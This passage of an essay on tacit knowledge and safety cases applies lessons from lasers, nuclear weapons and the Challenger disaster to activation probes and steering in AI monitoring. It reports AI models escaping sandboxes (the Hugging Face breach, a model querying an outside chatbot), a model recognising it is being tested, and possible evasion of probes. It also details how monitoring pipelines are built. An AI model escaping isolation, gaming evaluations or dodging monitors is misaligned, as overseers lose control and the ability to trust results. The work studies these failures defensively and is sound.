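| Relational | People keep it secret, think it obvious, or haven't noticed that it matters | The length of the laser's lead |
| Somatic | It lies in bodily skill | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | It lies in a community's practices, which people learn by taking part | Cycling in traffic, where riders have to judge what drivers expect |

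Relational knowledge has gone unsaid, but its holders could write it down if they knew what a reader needed. Collective knowledge is the hardest to write down. Taber, who reviewed the book, reports that Collins regards individuals as parasites on knowledge that society holds. A written list of traffic customs would miss many of them and go out of date as they changed.

Tacit knowledge can also disappear. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers relied on judgement to decide how far they could trust a computer model of a new weapon. They had developed this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement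 would be lost and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented".

"Uninvented" is a strong word, because later designers would still have the published physics and would know that a bomb is possible. But physicists have underestimated how much other work a bomb takes. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. An AI company could lose know-how in the same way, on a much smaller scale, if the one engineer who understood its monitoring probes left.

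### Which kind steering and probing lore is

Most steering and probing lore looks relational. The sorting below is the author's own, and a survey of practitioners could prove it wrong.

| Know-how | Likely kind | How to make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer and strength to try first | Relational | Publish the scores for the other layers and strengths |
| Which tokens to leave out when averaging activations | Relational, and easy to overlook | Publish the code, and run it both ways |
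| Seeing that a steered text is starting to break down | Partly a trained eye | Have several people score the same texts without knowing the strength |
| Deciding whether a request is harmful or a reply is sycophantic | Collective | Use several labellers and report how often they disagree |

A laser builder has to make a physical object from a diagram, but a steering experiment is almost entirely code. Anyone who runs Vogel's script for the honesty vector repeats exactly what she did. She didn't explain in the script why she steered thirteen layers or whether she tried others, but she could have done so in a comment.

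The field has had details similar to the overlong lead, such as the normalisation step missing from the original DoLa study and the choice of whether to leave out each text's first tokens when fitting the J-lens. A reader could easily miss either detail, though it could be explained in a line.

Experiments with AI systems also suggest that personal contact matters less here than it did for lasers. Wang and colleagues built a system that designed mostly competent tests of published claims without seeing the papers or visiting the original laboratories. But the system had learned from a great deal of published text, which may include advice that a newcomer would otherwise get from colleagues.

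Labelling is the main case where safety engineering may rely on unwritten knowledge. A probe for harmful requests learns from examples that people have marked as harmful, and those people draw on shared ideas about what is dangerous, rude or suspicious. Written guidelines help, but labellers still have to interpret them. Researchers can test this judgement by measuring whether a second group of labellers agrees, but they can't replace it with a formula, so a safety team has to keep people who can exercise it.

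### The evidence behind established safety practice

Conventional safety engineering has not always met the standard of evidence that critics ask of AI developers. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid examined standards for software whose failure could kill people. These standards typically assign software an integrity level based on how serious a failure would be, then prescribe development methods for that level. McDermid objected that little evidence showed the methods produced the reliability associated with the level. He wanted developers to offer evidence about the finished software.

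Testing alone can't always supply that evidence. For the most critical aircraft functions, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, so they have to rely on analysis, good design and judgement. Claims about a monitoring probe are usually far more modest. To show that a probe misses fewer than 1% of a certain type of attack, a company needs to test it on about 300 independent attacks, if the probe catches all of them.

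Rae and colleagues published *A Manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* in 2020, almost twenty years after McDermid's paper. They argue that safety research should rely much more on close observation of what people do at work, including safety specialists. Like McDermid, they criticize the evidence for the usual practices but do not find that the practices fail. Many of those practices are untested in the sense used for steering rules.

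Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how experienced people can come to accept a warning sign. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas wasn't supposed to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they widened their idea of acceptable damage. Every safe return made erosion seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed on Challenger and all seven astronauts died.

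Vaughan found that the people involved in the Challenger launch decision had mostly followed the rules. They had discussed the O-ring erosion in formal reviews and recorded their reasons for accepting it, so written records alone weren't enough to prevent the accident. A record helps if it also states in advance what result would make the team stop.

The Challenger accident shows what can happen when an organisation dismisses judgement that nobody has put into numbers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that the cold was dangerous. They couldn't quantify the danger to NASA's satisfaction, and their own managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that NASA's technical culture left little room for hunches.

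The data to support this hunch already existed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that O-rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest earlier flights, but on only three of roughly 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been well under 1%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between "cold" and "warm" was chosen after seeing the data. Even so, a chart of every flight would have made the pattern visible that evening. The engineers knew about a relationship between temperature and damage, but they ran out of time to turn that knowledge into evidence.

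### Expert judgement and checkable evidence

Some argue that expert judgement is indispensable and that waiting for papers makes systems less safe. Developers release new models every few months, and formal publication is too slow to keep up, as Hobbhahn complained. A team that refused to act without a published test would often leave a system with no monitor. Even a good test needs experts to decide which attacks to include and what counts as catching one.

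The opposing position is that safety claims must rest on evidence that an outsider can check, usually presented in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) bases its proposal on the principle that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. If a developer can say only that its experts are confident, a regulator cannot distinguish good judgement from wishful thinking.

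A recent incident supports the demand for outside checks. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do, although few people were better placed to make that estimate. The misjudgement left the model without a monitor that might have revealed the mistake, though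 one failure doesn't show that such judgements are usually wrong.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if using a safeguard and relying on it are separate decisions. Suppose a company already has an AI reviewer that catches 90% of attacks, and an engineer quickly builds a probe that catches 60%. If both examine every conversation, either can raise an alarm, and their misses are independent, together they catch

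1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96%

To save money, the company might instead let the probe decide which conversations the reviewer sees. An attack then has to get the attention of both, so they catch

0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

The same untested probe improves safety when it runs alongside existing safeguards and badly weakens it when it screens what they see. Lore may be a good enough reason to add a probe alongside them, as long as its false alarms don't overwhelm the staff, but a company needs evidence before it lets the probe do the screening. If the reviewer is too expensive to run on everything, 54% may still be better than the realistic alternative, but the company shouldn't claim 90%.

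### Success on test tasks

In pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted, researchers judge a method by its success on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for something they want but can't yet test. They don't have to settle what a steering vector represents if it helps with the task. The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then requires them to find a task that shows whether they have learned anything true and useful.

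Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to behave perfectly in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that vector while the model ran. Nanda says the model then seemed to stop thinking it was in a test, which made the evaluation useful again. He also says the vector came from a single pair of prompts, far fewer than the 50 to 100 pairs that Mitra recommends.

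Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that matters outside the task. Researchers have to rule out other causes that would produce the same success on the task but not outside it. In the Claude example, subtracting the vector might stop the model mentioning tests while it still recognised them. It might also make the model behave worse simply by disturbing its activations. Using such a result in a safety case would require showing that random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect, and that the steered model behaves as the model does with real users.

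Nanda partly agrees, since he asks for tasks that researchers believe are decent proxies and warns that researchers can easily fool themselves. Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration, but they object to relying on it in safety-critical uses, where engineers have to ask why it works and when it will stop working. They and Nanda disagree mostly about how much proof of transfer to require.

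The answer depends on what the method is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about what the numbers in an activation mean. A classifier needs only a representation in which a linear boundary can separate the two groups, whereas editing a model's knowledge requires researchers to isolate individual elements. By this standard, a company with a monitoring probe has to show that the probe separates harmful from harmless conversations in the traffic it will monitor, but doesn't have to prove that it has found the model's own concept of harm.

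### A monitoring probe at a borrowed layer

Suppose a company wants a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on a new model with 60 layers. An engineer trains the probe at layer 40 because a layer two-thirds of the way through worked well on the previous model. Nobody recorded how well that layer worked or compared it with others.

The engineer can't appeal to a standard choice of layer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method as training a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one particular layer, without specifying which. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that Anthropic's probes read all layers of the model while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer. Reading all layers avoids the choice, but gives the probe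 many more numbers in which to find accidental patterns.

To test the borrowed layer, the company divides its labelled conversations into three sets, for training the probes, choosing between them and final scoring. It trains a probe at every layer of the new model. For each one it sets the threshold so that the probe flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and it finds that layer 28 does best on the set for choosing. The final set contains 200 attacks of each type. These are the invented results:

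| Type of attack | Missed at layer 40 | Missed at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 2% | 1% |
| Absent from training | 9% | 4% |
| Hidden in long conversations | 35% | 6% |

The borrowed layer looks fine on familiar attacks. The difference shows up only in the harder tests, which a team relying on its memory of the previous model might never have run.

Suppose the safety case requires 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 10% of each type of attack. A probe at layer 28 meets this requirement even for long conversations, where it missed 12 of 200 attacks. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would miss 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A probe at layer 40 clearly fails on long conversations and also falls short on attacks absent from training. It missed 9% of those, which could easily happen by chance if its true miss rate were 10%.

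The calculation treats the attacks as independent. Two hundred rewordings of five basic attacks would provide much less evidence, so the company should also report how many basic attacks it used.

If layer 40 had met the limit for every type, the safety case could have accepted it. The case has to show that the probe is good enough for its stated use, wherever the idea came from. The sweep over all layers would still show how much performance the company loses by keeping the borrowed layer, and whether neighbouring layers do about as well. A good layer surrounded by poor ones may have scored well by chance, and might do worse after a small change to the model.

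| A safety case could accept | It could not accept |
|---|---|
| A sweep over the layers of the deployed model | "Everyone probes at two-thirds depth" |
| Misses and false alarms on conversations kept for the final test | Scores on the conversations used to choose the layer or threshold |
| A recorded reason for the choice, with the alternatives tried | The word of a senior engineer |
| New tests after each change to the model | Good results from the previous model alone |
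| Alarms on simulated attacks slipped into real traffic | Months without an alarm |

The recorded reason can be ordinary. "We started at layer 40 because of experience with the last model, then moved to layer 28 after the sweep" is honest and useful, since a later engineer would know that the starting layer came from lore and that the move to layer 28 had evidence behind it.

Months without an alarm are particularly suspect, because a probe that can't detect anything wouldn't raise one either. A team may also relax its limits after a quiet period, much as happened after safe shuttle flights. Suppose staff tire of false alarms and raise the threshold six times, each time losing 5% of the attacks that the probe still caught. A probe that first caught 95% of attacks would then catch about 70%, though no single change looked serious. The company can guard against this by setting a maximum acceptable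 miss rate in advance and repeating the full test after every change.

Some claims would be impossible to establish even with all these tests. A company that wants to detect a model secretly working against it may have few or no real examples, so it has to train and test the probe on staged ones. In its safety case, the company can then claim only that the probe detects behaviour like that in the staged examples. Training can also teach a model to avoid detection if the probe's output affects the model's rewards. The two systems that *AI Safety at the Frontier* compares were built to catch misuse by people, and neither addresses this problem.

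### How laboratories used these methods in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began using probes as the first step in monitoring its own models. The probes run on every token generated in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where models at or above a certain capability level use tools. Suspicious cases go to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI said the whole monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

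OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", the first stage of its monitoring system, followed by an AI reviewer and an investigating agent. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. A safety case needs these kinds of evidence, and they matter most for the probes because the later stages depend on what the probes pass on.

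Anthropic's system has a similar structure. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the system's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so only the probe checks the other 94.5%. Anthropic had already tested the probe on its own model against prolonged attack attempts, so it didn't have to rely on anyone's experience with earlier models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises what the company mainly relies on at each stage:

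| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards have to pass a review. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone (training the model to behave as intended) to prevent harm during research. At that stage it depends on isolation, which it can test directly by having its strongest models try to break out. Before staff can use a model in their work, OpenAI also replays records of earlier coding tasks to see how the new model behaves, which is closer to real use than a set of artificial questions.

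The monitoring has caught at least one real escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so in a similar case most of the delay would come from people deciding whether to give the order. The incident shows that the system as a whole can work, but we can't tell from it how much the probes contributed or how many escapes the system has missed.

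Steering plays a smaller part in this record, and its clearest safety use is still for testing models, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers from Anthropic and the MATS training programme have also tried it as a safeguard. They found a direction in the activations that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant persona, and limited how far the activations could move along it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this cut the success of persona-based jailbreaks by about 60% without lowering scores on four standard tests. The researchers tried it only on open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and its side effects on a model's character are unclear. A company that wanted to use it on a different model would have to repeat the tests on that model.

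In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody planned. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

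An outsider can check evidence without the company publishing it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor checking a probe could ask to see the layer sweep, add attacks that the company had never seen, and interview the engineer who chose the layer. This could let outsiders check internal know-how within weeks, without waiting for a conference. Its value to everyone else will depend on how much the assessors can see and how freely they can report.
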